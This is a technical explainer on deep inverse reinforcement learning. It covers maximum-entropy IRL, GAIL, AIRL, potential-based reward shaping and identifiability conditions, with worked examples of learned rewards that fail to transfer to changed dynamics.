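# Overfitting, reward shaping and unstable training in deep inverse reinforcement learning

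## How a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which gives situations or actions a numerical score, from demonstrations by an agent assumed to act well under it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. But reward functions are hard to write. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even putting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial one. People can often show a robot how to do a task like this, or how to drive, long before they can say what score they are maximising.

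A simpler option is to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast learning how an expert acts with learning why. The main advantage of IRL is that the learned reward can be used to compute new behaviour when the robot's body or surroundings change, but this works only if the reward is still right under the new conditions. Deep IRL, which represents the reward with a neural network, can handle far more complex tasks than earlier versions, but the learned reward can also be wrong in more ways.

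### A corridor with a charger

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after an action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

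For example, suppose a robot can move left or right in a corridor of three cells, with a charger in the right-hand cell. Moving left in the left-hand cell leaves it where it is. A move onto the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Under the best policy, it is 1 in the middle cell and 0.9 in the left one. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards, so moving left from the middle has a Q of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better it is to take action a first than to follow the policy from the start. Under the best policy, it is −0.19 for moving left from the middle, −0.09 for moving left against the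 wall, and 0 for moving right from either cell.

### From demonstrations to a likelihood

IRL replaces the reward in this description with demonstrations. The task is to find a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense, but too many rewards fit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds the next state's discounted "potential" minus the current state's. But Gleave and Toyer note that many other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

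Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, gets further by assuming something about how experts err. The expert chooses better behaviour with exponentially higher probability. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) has probability

p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z_θ, with R_θ(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t).

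Here r_θ is the reward, θ is its adjustable parameters, and Z_θ is the sum of exp(R_θ) over all feasible trajectories. A clumsy demonstration now has a low probability instead of zero probability, which matters when the experts are human. The zero reward also no longer explains the demonstrations perfectly, because it predicts random behavior, which is unlikely to produce purposeful demonstrations.

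Random dynamics need more care. A common recipe, which Gammelli and colleagues also give, multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show where this goes wrong. Suppose a safe route reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. The recipe treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can buy for a penalty of log 2, so with a low enough discount factor it predicts an expert who gambles. The "causal" version of the method avoids this by modelling one action at a time:

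π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)),

where Q_soft(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the expected V_soft of the next state, and V_soft(s) is the logarithm of Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a)). The exponent is a softened advantage. Under this model, then, the log-probability of an action equals its advantage, an identity that turns out to matter a good deal for AIRL.

Fitting the reward means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. In the deterministic case the objective is

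L(θ) = E_expert[R_θ(τ)] − log Z_θ.

The gradient of the first term is the gradient of R_θ averaged over the demonstrations. The gradient of log Z_θ is Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇R_θ(τ), which is again an average of ∇R_θ, only over the trajectories that the current reward predicts. Those are the trajectories of the policy that is optimal, in the softened sense, for the current reward. Hence

∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t)] − E_policy[Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t)].

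Each step raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes, and the fitting stops when the two averages cancel. Gleave and Toyer derive the same expression for random dynamics, assuming that the transitions in the demonstrations match the true dynamics. That assumption is reasonable for a large dataset but doubtful for a handful of recordings.

In the corridor example, suppose the reward has one free number per cell, all three start at zero, and there is no discounting. The robot makes two moves from the left-hand cell. The expert visits each cell once. With zero reward, the predicted policy moves at random and averages 2 visits to the left cell, 0.75 to the middle and 0.25 to the charger. The gradient is the expert's visits minus the predicted visits, which is −1 for the left cell, +0.25 for the middle and +0.75 for the charger. The update correctly raises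 the charger's reward the most, but it also raises the middle cell's reward because the expert passes through it to reach the charger, even though the true reward there is zero.

### The alternating loop

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a neural network to this scheme with very little change to the rest. Their algorithm uses the network to compute a reward for every state, solves for the corresponding policy by a softened form of value iteration (repeatedly updating V and Q until they settle), and calculates how often that policy would visit each state. It then subtracts these counts from the expert's and passes the difference back through the network as an error signal. These steps require known dynamics and a state space small enough to sweep through, neither of which is available for a walking robot.

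Guided cost learning (2016) replaces the exact calculation with sampling. It runs a separate policy and uses the resulting trajectories to estimate the second average in the gradient. The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the algorithm weights each trajectory by exp(R_θ(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the policy's probability of producing it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues warn in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that this estimate becomes very noisy if the policy misses trajectories to which the reward gives a high score. Mixing the demonstrations into the sample helps because the fitted reward scores them highly.

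Most deep IRL methods share the resulting loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Update the reward network so that it scores the demonstrations higher and the recorded trajectories lower.
3. Update the policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the new reward.
4. Go back to the first step.

This saves a lot of computation, because the reinforcement learning problem doesn't have to be solved in full before each change to the reward. However, the gradient is only approximate, because it comes from a policy that lags behind the reward, and the importance weights that should correct for the lag are noisy.

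### GAIL and AIRL

Two well-known versions of the loop use ideas from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. In IRL, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real data.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the version known as GAIL. Its discriminator D(s, a) is an unrestricted classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and the policy earns reward for pairs that pass as the expert's. For a fixed policy the best possible discriminator, as *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states it, is

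D(s, a) = ρ_expert(s, a) / (ρ_expert(s, a) + ρ_policy(s, a)).

The occupancy measure ρ is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits a state and takes an action there. Ho and Ermon prove that matching occupancy measures in this way gives the same policy as running IRL with a suitable penalty on the reward, then running reinforcement learning on the result. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL's objective as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard distance between distributions) between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus.

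So GAIL produces the policy that IRL would have produced, but not a usable reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the two occupancy measures are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which actions are better. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as IRL for this reason. The distinction is fair, but GAIL runs the same loop as IRL, and many of the loop's problems affect both.

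AIRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repairs this with an idea that Finn and colleagues had worked out for whole trajectories. The policy's probability for its own action is already known, so the discriminator has no need to learn it and can take it as an input:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Training the discriminator D adjusts only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as maximum-entropy IRL requires.

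Suppose, for example, that the expert takes some action with probability 0.8, the learner takes it with probability 0.2, and both visit the state equally often. The best f for that action is log 0.8, D is 0.8, and the learner's reward is log 4, about 1.39. As the learner's probability rises to 0.8, D falls to 0.5 and the learner's reward falls to 0. But f stays at log 0.8, about −0.22, so it keeps the information that GAIL loses at convergence.

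This leaves the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is the advantage by the identity above. The advantage compares each move with the best move in the training environment but contains no reference to the charger. Fu and colleagues therefore give f more structure, f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. The network g is the reward to keep, and h is a shaping term meant to account for the rest.

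### What the network gains, and what it leaves open

Before deep IRL, the reward was usually a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as speed or distance to the nearest obstacle. If the true reward has this form, a policy that matches the expert's average (discounted) feature totals earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. But Ho and Ermon observe that when no combination of the features explains the expert well, an algorithm confined to them cannot be expected to recover the expert's behaviour.

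A neural network can learn features, so researchers don't have to guess them in advance. Wulfmeier and colleagues show that the linear method is a special case of a network, with a single linear output and no hidden layers. Adding layers lets the reward depend on interactions between features, and a large enough network can approximate practically any reward. Convolutional layers can learn spatial features from a raw grid.

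A linear reward over ten features has ten weights to fit, while a network may have many thousands, and the gradient constrains them only through averages over the states that the expert and the learner visited. In other states, the initial weights and the architecture determine the reward. Ho and Ermon write that IRL over all possible cost functions "can easily overfit" a finite dataset. In their limiting case, with no penalty on the cost, the policy must match the recorded data exactly, so it must never enter a state-action pair that the recordings lack, which rules out nearly every pair in a large environment. Gleave and Toyer also note that a non-linear reward loses the original feature-matching justification and keeps only the maximum-likelihood one, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

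### Three failures

The reward network can memorise the demonstrations, giving high scores to the particular states and actions in the recordings and low scores to everything else, including behaviour the expert would have accepted. For example, a driver who passes a parked car with slightly more room than anyone did in the data gets a low score. The training loss does not reveal this problem, because such a reward still separates the expert's data from the learner's well.

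Even with unlimited data, a learned reward can be entangled with the dynamics, meaning that it depends on how the training environment works and can lead to the wrong behaviour in another. Suppose that a network in the corridor example has learned the advantages as its reward, which are 0 for the "right" command and −0.19 or −0.09 for "left". In the original corridor, this reward produces the optimal policy. Now somebody crosses the motor wires, so that "right" drives the robot left. The robot's best policy under the learned reward is to issue "right" forever, which earns 0 at every step and leaves it against the left wall. With the true reward, it would relearn its controls and reach the charger. A disentangled reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set.

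Finally, training may never settle. Each reward update fits data from a policy that the next step replaces, and each policy update optimizes a reward that is about to change. The reward and policy can oscillate, or the discriminator can become so accurate that its output provides no information about how to improve the policy. Even if the policy ends up behaving well, the final reward has been fitted to the mistakes of recent policies and not necessarily to those of earlier ones.

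### Three measurements

Papers on deep IRL report several kinds of result under the general heading of performance, and it is easy to take one for another.

The most common way to evaluate a learned reward is to take the policy trained alongside it and score that policy with the true reward in the training environment. Fu and colleagues concede that their own benchmark results of this type amount to "testing on the training set". A high score shows that the training loop as a whole can imitate, but it is weak evidence about the final reward, because the policy learned from every reward produced during training. The learned reward may not even contain any information from the demonstrations. In Hopper, a simulated robot task described by Gleave and Toyer, a fixed positive reward at every step until the episode ends is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Some network architectures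 force the learned reward to be positive throughout, so they can "solve" such a task whatever the demonstrations contained. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length, so that a policy cannot collect more reward by prolonging the episode.

The retraining test freezes the learned reward and uses it to train a new, randomly initialised policy in the original environment. The new policy starts with mistakes that the old policy had stopped making long before training ended, and only the final reward is available to correct them. A converged GAIL discriminator always fails this test, because it outputs 0.5 everywhere and so ranks no behaviour above any other. A reward entangled with the environment's dynamics can pass, because the test leaves those dynamics unchanged.

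The transfer test also freezes the reward, but trains a new policy on it under changed dynamics, start states or goals. It measures whether the learned reward still works in new conditions, which is the promise of IRL. Running the old policy unmodified in the changed environment would test only the policy. A poor result can mean either that the reward is bad or that the reinforcement learning algorithm cannot cope with the new task. To tell these apart, Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on the true reward in each changed environment, which shows how high a score the algorithm could have reached.

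## Proofs about shaping and state-only rewards

A transfer test measures one learned reward in one changed environment, while a proof can cover every environment of a certain kind, but under assumptions that real training meets only approximately. The results below assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities in every state. They therefore exclude problems caused by limited data or unstable training, but show that many others remain.

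### The shaping theorem

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, but this easily backfires. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

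Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each transition

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The rewards r and r + F then have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics. Without discounting, an agent that rides a bicycle in a circle gets no net reward from F, because its gains and losses from F cancel over the full loop.

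The proof takes a few lines. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where E averages over next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen adds that the values of every other policy shift in the same way, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Without discounting, the final state must have zero potential. The argument also applies to the softened values of maximum-entropy IRL, because log Σ exp(Q) shifts by Φ just as the maximum does.

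Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can produce a suboptimal policy in some environment. This helps engineers choose which hints to add to a reward. The difficulty for IRL is that it can't use an optimal expert's demonstrations to distinguish r from r + F, and there are infinitely many potentials that could define F.

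The phrase "whatever the dynamics" depends on what the reward takes as its input. F uses the state that the agent actually reached. A network that receives only s and a has to fill in the next state from training, so what it stores is

r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the next state in the training environment (assuming deterministic dynamics). Under new dynamics, the stored number still refers to the old next state. So the entanglement comes from writing a shaped reward as a function of the action, and not from shaping as such.

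### What an unrestricted discriminator learns

AIRL's simplest discriminator, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), puts no limit on the function f(s, a). The best possible discriminator for a given policy is still ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_policy), and setting the two expressions equal gives

exp(f(s, a)) / π(a | s) = ρ_expert(s, a) / ρ_policy(s, a).

Each occupancy measure is the frequency of visits to the state times the probability of the action there. The learner's π(a | s) therefore cancels, which leaves

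f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(ρ_expert(s) / ρ_policy(s)),

where π_E is the expert's policy. During training, the second term gives a bonus to states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. It vanishes once the learner matches the expert, and f settles at log π_E(a | s). Fu and colleagues get there more quickly, by noting that D must equal 0.5 everywhere at that point, which forces exp(f) to equal π_E. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is the expert's soft advantage.

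The advantage is r(s, a) + γE[V_soft(s′)] − V_soft(s), which is the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential. Klassen suggests that engineers who want fast learning approximate this potential, because it makes the optimal value zero in every state and the learner needs to look only one step ahead. AIRL's unrestricted version therefore finds an excellent reward for relearning the same task in the same environment.

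Anywhere else, it hardly works as a reward at all. Take log π_E as the reward under any dynamics, and try zero as the soft value of every state. The soft Bellman equation becomes

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(log π_E(a | s) + γ · 0) = log 1 = 0,

so zero is the correct value, and the optimal policy is exp(log π_E), which is π_E again. The next state has dropped out of the calculation. Whatever the new environment looks like, the best policy under this reward is to take the expert's old actions with the expert's old probabilities. IRL has then become a roundabout way of copying the expert.

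### An example with two actions

Suppose a robot in a start state can choose action a, which leads to state x, or action b, which leads to state y. Being in x gives a reward of 1, being in y or the start state gives 0, and the episode ends after x or y. With γ = 0.9 and ordinary rather than soft values, Q is 0.9 for a and 0 for b. The value of the start state is therefore 0.9, and the advantages are 0 for a and −0.9 for b.

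If a now leads to y and b leads to x, a robot that trains on the frozen advantages still chooses a, because a's advantage of 0 is higher than b's −0.9, and its true return is 0. A robot that trains on a state-only reward of 1 for x and 0 for y chooses b and gets a true return of 0.9.

The same failure occurs in a less clear-cut form with a maximum-entropy expert. In the original environment, this expert takes action a with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or about 0.71. The logarithms of its two action probabilities are −0.34 and −1.24, which again differ by 0.9. After the swap, a robot trained with these logarithms as its rewards still takes a 71% of the time and gets an average true return of 0.26, compared with 0.64 if it had been trained on the true reward.

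A network that also receives the next state could have learned a shaped reward that still works after the swap. With potentials of 0.9 for the start, 1 for x and 0 for y, the move to x scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and the move to y scores −0.9, whichever action caused it. A robot trained on this reward after the swap chooses b. But the training data can't distinguish this reward from a table of action scores, because a and x always occur together in the original environment.

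### AIRL's theorems

Fu and colleagues remove the choice by giving the reward network g only the state as input. In the structured form f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), g therefore cannot encode that action a is good. They then ask when g will be disentangled and so still produce the right optimal policy under new dynamics.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the true reward r depends only on the state. If IRL finds a state-only reward r′ with the same optimal policy as r in the training environment, and that environment satisfies a condition called decomposability, then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

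Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fu and colleagues point out that the condition holds if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay in any state.

The proof reuses the algebra of shaping. If r and r′ produce the same soft policy, their Q-functions differ only by some function of the state, u(s). Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

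r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average E[u(s′)] must be the same for every action in s. Fu and colleagues conclude that all possible next states of s have the same u. Linked states therefore share one value of u, and u is constant if every state is linked. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which changes nothing if all episodes have the same length.

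An appendix applies similar reasoning to the two networks, g and h. In a deterministic environment, the best f is the advantage r(s) + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s). If the dynamics are also decomposable, matching this term by term with g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) shows that g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to an additive constant. AIRL would then have recovered as much about a state-only reward as an expert's behaviour can reveal.

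Theorem 5.2 goes in the other direction and says that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. For rewards of the form r′(s, a), this follows because under some dynamics every action in s leads to the same next state. If the true reward is state-only, all actions in s are then equally good, so r′(s, a) must be the same for all of them. Fu and colleagues instead use a loop of three states, where swapping the effects of two actions makes an agent with a shaped reward visit the bad state forever.

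They state the theorem for rewards of the form r′(s, a, s′), which is too strong. By the shaping theorem, r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has the right optimal policy under all dynamics, yet it depends on the next state, so a state-only reward is sufficient but not necessary. The practical advice still holds, because a reward that depends on the action is unsafe when the true reward does not.

### Environments that move in step

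Without decomposability, a state-only reward can still contain shaping. For example, suppose an environment has two layers of states, and every move leads from one layer to the other. If the first layer has a potential of 0, the second has a potential of 1, and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to every move out of the first layer and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 to every move out of the second. These amounts depend only on the robot's current state, so a state-only reward can include them.

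Over a round trip the additions cancel, since 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and the robot behaves exactly as it would under the true reward. This no longer holds when new dynamics let the robot wait. Suppose the true reward is 1 in the second layer and 0 in the first. A robot that starts in the first layer and keeps alternating gets a total of about 4.74 under both the true reward and the shaped one. If it can now stay in the first layer, it gets a shaped reward of 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 9. It therefore stays there forever, and its true return is 0.

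This environment is not decomposable, because no state leads to both layers, so it shows why Theorem 5.1 needs such a condition. How much the condition matters depends on how the environment changes. The two-action environment also violates it, since no move leads back to the start, but swapping the actions there did not harm the state-only reward. This is because x and y are linked to each other, which fixes the difference between their rewards, and the robot still had to go from the start to one of them.

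### When actions have no effect

Random dynamics cause a more serious problem. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every action in every state leads to all states with equal probability. One state earns 10 more than the rest. The maximum-entropy expert can't influence where it goes, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random. It would do the same if all states earned the same reward, or if that one state earned 10 less than the rest.

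Kim and colleagues use this example to criticize the faulty formula for trajectory probabilities under random dynamics, but it also refutes Theorem 5.1 as Fu and colleagues state it. Any state can lead to any other in one step, so all states are linked. The true reward depends only on the state, and a constant reward produces the expert's policy exactly. But if new dynamics let the robot choose its destination, the special state is the best choice under the true reward, while all destinations are equally good under the constant reward.

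The mistake is inferring equal values from equal averages. Theorem 5.1 requires u to be the same in every possible next state of s, but the algebra shows only that the average of u is the same for every action. The inference is valid in a deterministic environment, where each action has a single next state and the average is therefore the value itself. Here, every action averages u over the same states with the same weights, so the averages are equal whatever u is.

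Many real environments contain parts that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or traffic lights. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result about identifying the reward in environments with such exogenous variables. A delivery robot's route may show how it copes with rain, but not whether its owner prefers rain to sunshine. This gap in the reward matters only if somebody deploys the robot where it can affect these variables, for instance with a button that changes the traffic lights.

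### The corrected condition

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, put the theory on firmer ground. They first describe every reward that fits a given maximum-entropy policy. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π_E and has v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

Setting every state value v to 0 gives AIRL's unrestricted solution. In an environment with n states and k actions, a state-action reward has nk numbers, but the expert's policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

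Requiring a state-only reward can remove almost all of this freedom, and Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. They observe that the role of actions in the original version is "not precisely stated" and that on some readings the condition is insufficient. In their version, pick any reference action a₀ and ask which functions u satisfy

Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] u(s′) = 0 for every state s and action a,

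where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. Constant functions always do. If they are the only ones, and if some state-only reward explains the expert at all, then that reward is unique up to a constant. If any other u satisfies the equations, it isn't. In other words, the expert must be able to influence the average of every non-constant potential, somewhere in the environment.

A three-state example shows the difference from linking. From any state, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while action b leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. All the states are linked, and the choice of action affects where the expert goes. But the equations reduce to 0.4 × (u(1) − u(2)) = 0, which doesn't constrain u(3). The expert's behaviour shows how state 1 compares with state 2, but the reward for state 3 could be very high or very low, because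 the expert lands there a fifth of the time whichever action it takes. A third action with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would show how state 3 compares with the others.

Cao and colleagues also give a simpler test for two kinds of environment. In deterministic environments, linking all the states, a condition they call "reward-decomposability", is both necessary and sufficient, as Fu and colleagues had assumed. The same is true in a random environment if, from every state, the agent has at least as many actions as there are possible next states and the transition probabilities of those actions are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). The three-state environment meets this requirement with three actions but not with two.

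A reward that is identifiable in principle can still be hard to estimate accurately. If a and b in the three-state example shifted the probabilities by only 0.01 instead of 0.4, the reward difference between states 1 and 2 would remain identifiable. But the learner would have to divide the estimated difference in log-probabilities by 0.9 × 0.01, so an error of 0.1 in that estimate would become an error of about 11 in the difference between the states' values. With a shift of 0.4, the error would be about 0.28. Cao and colleagues make the general point that, because estimates contain errors, the system of equations must be well-conditioned in practice.

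Kim and colleagues answer a related question, so their condition does not replace the earlier one. They study deterministic environments with a fixed deadline, where the reward may depend on the action and the expert's policy may depend on the time left. They show that if the agent can get from any state to any other, the reward can be identified up to a constant with a long enough deadline exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. One state where the agent can stay still is enough to make such an environment aperiodic. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can remain in place.

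Aperiodicity does not guarantee that AIRL can identify a state-only reward, because AIRL usually learns from a policy that does not depend on the time step. Cao and colleagues give an example in which A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads to A. This environment is aperiodic because it has loops of two and three steps, and they show that a seven-step deadline identifies the reward. But B always leads to A, and the agent enters A only from B, so without a deadline, adding 0.9 to the reward in B and subtracting 1 in A leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The deadline helps because the agent can finish in B, gaining the 0.9 without losing the 1.

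### A further problem with random outcomes

Even when the data identify a state-only reward, AIRL's discriminator may not be able to recover it in an environment with random transitions. The discriminator takes s, a and s′ as input, but the expert and the learner have the same dynamics, so the probability of s′ cancels and the best f is still log π_E(a | s), which does not depend on s′. AIRL's form for f, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), does vary with s′ unless h has the same value at every possible next state.

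In the three-state example, every action can lead to every state, so h would have to be constant. Then f would not depend on the robot's action and couldn't represent a preference between a and b. Training therefore involves a tradeoff between fitting the expert's actions and ignoring luck. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, and they prove that g recovers the true reward only for deterministic environments. This limit is separate from the one Cao and colleagues fixed, since a learner that averaged over next states could avoid it.

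### What a state-only reward cannot express

Everything so far has assumed that the true reward depends only on the state, but many plausible rewards also depend on the action. A reward might penalize a motor's energy use or a rough grip on a cup, and people care whether a driver signals before turning even when the car ends up in the same place. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that there is generally no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit, and they describe AIRL as often choosing a state-only reward to help with transfer. The expert's real preferences may still depend on actions.

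Sometimes the expert's behaviour rules out a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when some function v satisfies

log π_E(a | s) − log π_E(a₀ | s) = γ Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

for every state and action. There are many more equations here than unknowns, so most policies fail. Suppose a robot can reach its charger with a quiet motor or a loud one, and both always take it to the same state. The right-hand side is then 0, so a state-only reward predicts that the expert uses each motor half the time. An expert who chooses the quiet one in 90% of cases makes the left-hand side log 9, or about 2.2, and no state-only reward can close that gap. A policy trained on the best available fit would be as noisy as chance allows.

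In this case the loss is visible because the learned reward fits the demonstrations badly. The problem is worse when the expert's dislike of an action can be explained as a dislike of a state. In the two-action environment, action a might also carry a reward of −1 for effort, while x still earns 1 and y earns 0. The Q-value of a is then −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and that of b is 0, so the expert prefers b. A state-only reward can reproduce this preference perfectly by making x worth 0.11 less than y, although the expert prefers being in x by 1 point. The equations above have a solution, and the learned reward would pass a retraining test.

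If the two actions are swapped again, the effortless action b leads to x and earns 0.9, the best possible result. But a robot trained on the state-only reward avoids x, so it takes action a, arrives in y and ends up with −1. The frozen advantages, which failed the earlier swap, are −0.1 for a and 0 for b, so a robot trained on them happens to choose correctly. Restricting the reward to states protects against one kind of error when the assumption behind it is true, but can introduce another when it is false.

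This drawback may have affected the imitation scores reported by Fu and colleagues. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained with state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version. The gap was much smaller on three other tasks. They did not isolate the cause, which could equally be a harder optimisation problem.

An engineer who already knows the penalty for effort, such as motor torque, can soften the state-only restriction by keeping that penalty in the reward as a fixed term and having the network learn only the part that depends on the state. The uniqueness condition stays the same because a known term adds no unknowns to the equations. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations by least squares, which gives a reward that fits the expert and depends on the action as little as possible, in a certain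 sense.

Redefining the state can also help. If the state includes the battery level, for example, a state-only reward can penalise energy use without referring to any action. Adding the robot's last action to the state undoes the benefit of a state-only reward, because the network can then score actions directly again. In the two-action environment, training would cover the states "in x after a" and "in y after b", but the swap would produce "in y after a" and "in x after b", for which the network has no data.

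## Proofs about several environments and limited data

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state removes the shaping ambiguity, but the true reward may also depend on actions, as it did for the robot whose reward penalized effort. Demonstrations from two environments can remove the ambiguity without this restriction, provided that the experts share one reward and the dynamics differ in the right way.

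### Two experts with the same reward

For that robot, action a cost 1 point and led to x, worth 1, while b was free and led to y, worth 0. A maximum-entropy expert's log-odds of choosing a over b are therefore −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. A second expert has the same reward but works where the actions are swapped, so its log-odds are −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Let d be the reward for taking a minus the reward for taking b, and let e be the reward in x minus the reward in y. Then

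d + 0.9e = −0.1 and d − 0.9e = −1.9.

Adding the equations gives d = −1, and subtracting them gives e = 1. Both values are correct, whereas the state-only reward fitted to the first expert alone ranked x below y.

The general method applies Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an expert to each environment i, with its own policy, soft values, transition probabilities and discount factor:

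r(s, a) = log π_i(a | s) + v_i(s) − γ_i Σ_s′ T_i(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′).

The reward on the left is the same in both environments, so the two right-hand sides must be equal:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s).

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding c to every reward raises v_i by c / (1 − γ_i) and changes neither policy. The coefficient matrix therefore has rank at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this rank is 2n − 1.

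Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to check, whereas the rank takes one numerical calculation. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the robot slipped to a random neighbouring cell.

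We can also state the condition using the shaping terms u(s) − γΣT(s′ | s, a)u(s′) that each environment allows. One expert's behavior determines the reward only up to a shaping term from that expert's environment. Adding a second expert leaves only the terms that both environments allow, and the condition requires these to be constants. The two-action environment doesn't quite meet the condition, because both experts pass through the start state exactly once, so their behavior can't reveal how the start state's reward compares with that of x or y.

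The experts can share the same dynamics if their discount factors differ. The condition is then the same one that Cao and colleagues gave for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, but here the reward may also depend on actions.

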